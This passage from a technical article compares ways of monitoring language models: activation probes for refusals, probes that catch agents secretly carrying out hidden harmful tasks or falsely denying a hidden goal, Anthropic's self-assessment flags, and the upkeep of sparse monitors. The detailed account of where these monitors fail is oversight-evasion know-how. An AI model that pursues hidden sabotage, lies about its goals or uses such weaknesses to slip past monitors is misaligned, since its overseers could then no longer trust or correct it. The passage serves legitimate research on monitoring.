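$$\Pi = \text{AUROC}_A + \text{AUROC}_B - 1$$

If both monitors judged only the prompt, and in the same way, they would rank the prompts identically. That ranking would predict one model's refusals exactly as well as it mispredicted the other's, so $\Pi$ would be 0. The models' own probability of starting with a refusal gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49. Scores read at the end of the instruction were largely independent of the model's decision, but scores read just before the reply tracked that decision. A monitor that tracks the decision is a poor backup, because a framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also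 lowers the monitor's score.

All 38 monitors used raw activations, so the study did not test sparse features. A sparse probe reads the same activations and could have the same weakness. The weakness might be easier to spot, though, if the chosen features included one for refusals.

### Probes for sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues, who studied sabotage, found that probes did better against text-based monitors. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents that were given a legitimate task and, in some runs, also told to complete a hidden harmful one. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "yes" with its score for "no".

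| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best text monitor that sees only actions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The probes needed far less computation than the text monitors. The comparison left out monitors that can read the agent's reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that reasoning to become less reliable evidence.

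None of the four probe designs used sparse features. The most flexible was a small transformer that combined activations from many tokens and six layers, which is far from a short, readable list of features. In a separate test, it distinguished true from false denials of a hidden goal with an AUROC of 99.5%. At thresholds set in advance, it caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of true ones. If one denial in 10,000 were false, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

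### Anthropic's self-assessment

An Anthropic method competes with sparse probes on readability as well as accuracy. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

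On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect harm that both missed.

The method adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the increase at less than 2% for about ten tokens of structured output. A probe on 20 features needs far less computation and can raise an alarm before the answer is complete.

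In the same report, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% on the smallest of four models to 96% on the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell. Sparse probes have not shown comparable recall on harms absent from their training data.

If harm occurred once in 10,000 exchanges, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true at a 1% false-positive rate. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses self-assessment to review exchanges afterwards rather than to block them. Every night, the system groups the flags by organisation and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

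Grouping flags by account helps because false alarms are scattered over many accounts, while misuse is often repeated by the same account. Suppose the team reviews any account with at least five flags in a day. If false alarms were independent, a harmless account with 50 conversations a day would reach that number about once in 7,000 days, while an account with 50 harmful conversations would typically get 39 flags. In practice, false alarms are not independent, since a security researcher's ordinary work might trigger them repeatedly. A sparse probe's flags could be grouped in the same way, but grouping would not help stop a single dangerous answer.

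Claude's one-sentence explanation is easier to read than a list of features, but it may not reflect what caused the flag. A sparse probe's score, by contrast, is exactly the sum of its terms.

### Upkeep when the model or SAE changes

Each new model requires more work to update a sparse monitor than a dense one. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026 and announced the upcoming release of Astra less than two months later. To replace a dense probe, a team runs its labelled prompts through the new model, refits the weights and resets the threshold.

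To replace a sparse probe, the team usually has to train a new SAE, often on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. It then has to describe the features, choose again which ones the probe will use, and have someone review the new list. If the team keeps the old SAE, it can skip the training, but someone still has to review the list.

A sidecar avoids most of this work because the monitor reads a model that the team controls and can leave unchanged. It requires extra computation to run a second model, although a probe on layer 12 needs only the first 12 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. A sidecar also can't detect information found only in the main model's activations, such as whether that model represents its own answer as true. It is therefore much better suited to detecting personal data than deception.

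Even with a sidecar, the team has to retest the threshold when the main model or its users change, and verifying a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless exchanges, the team can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.
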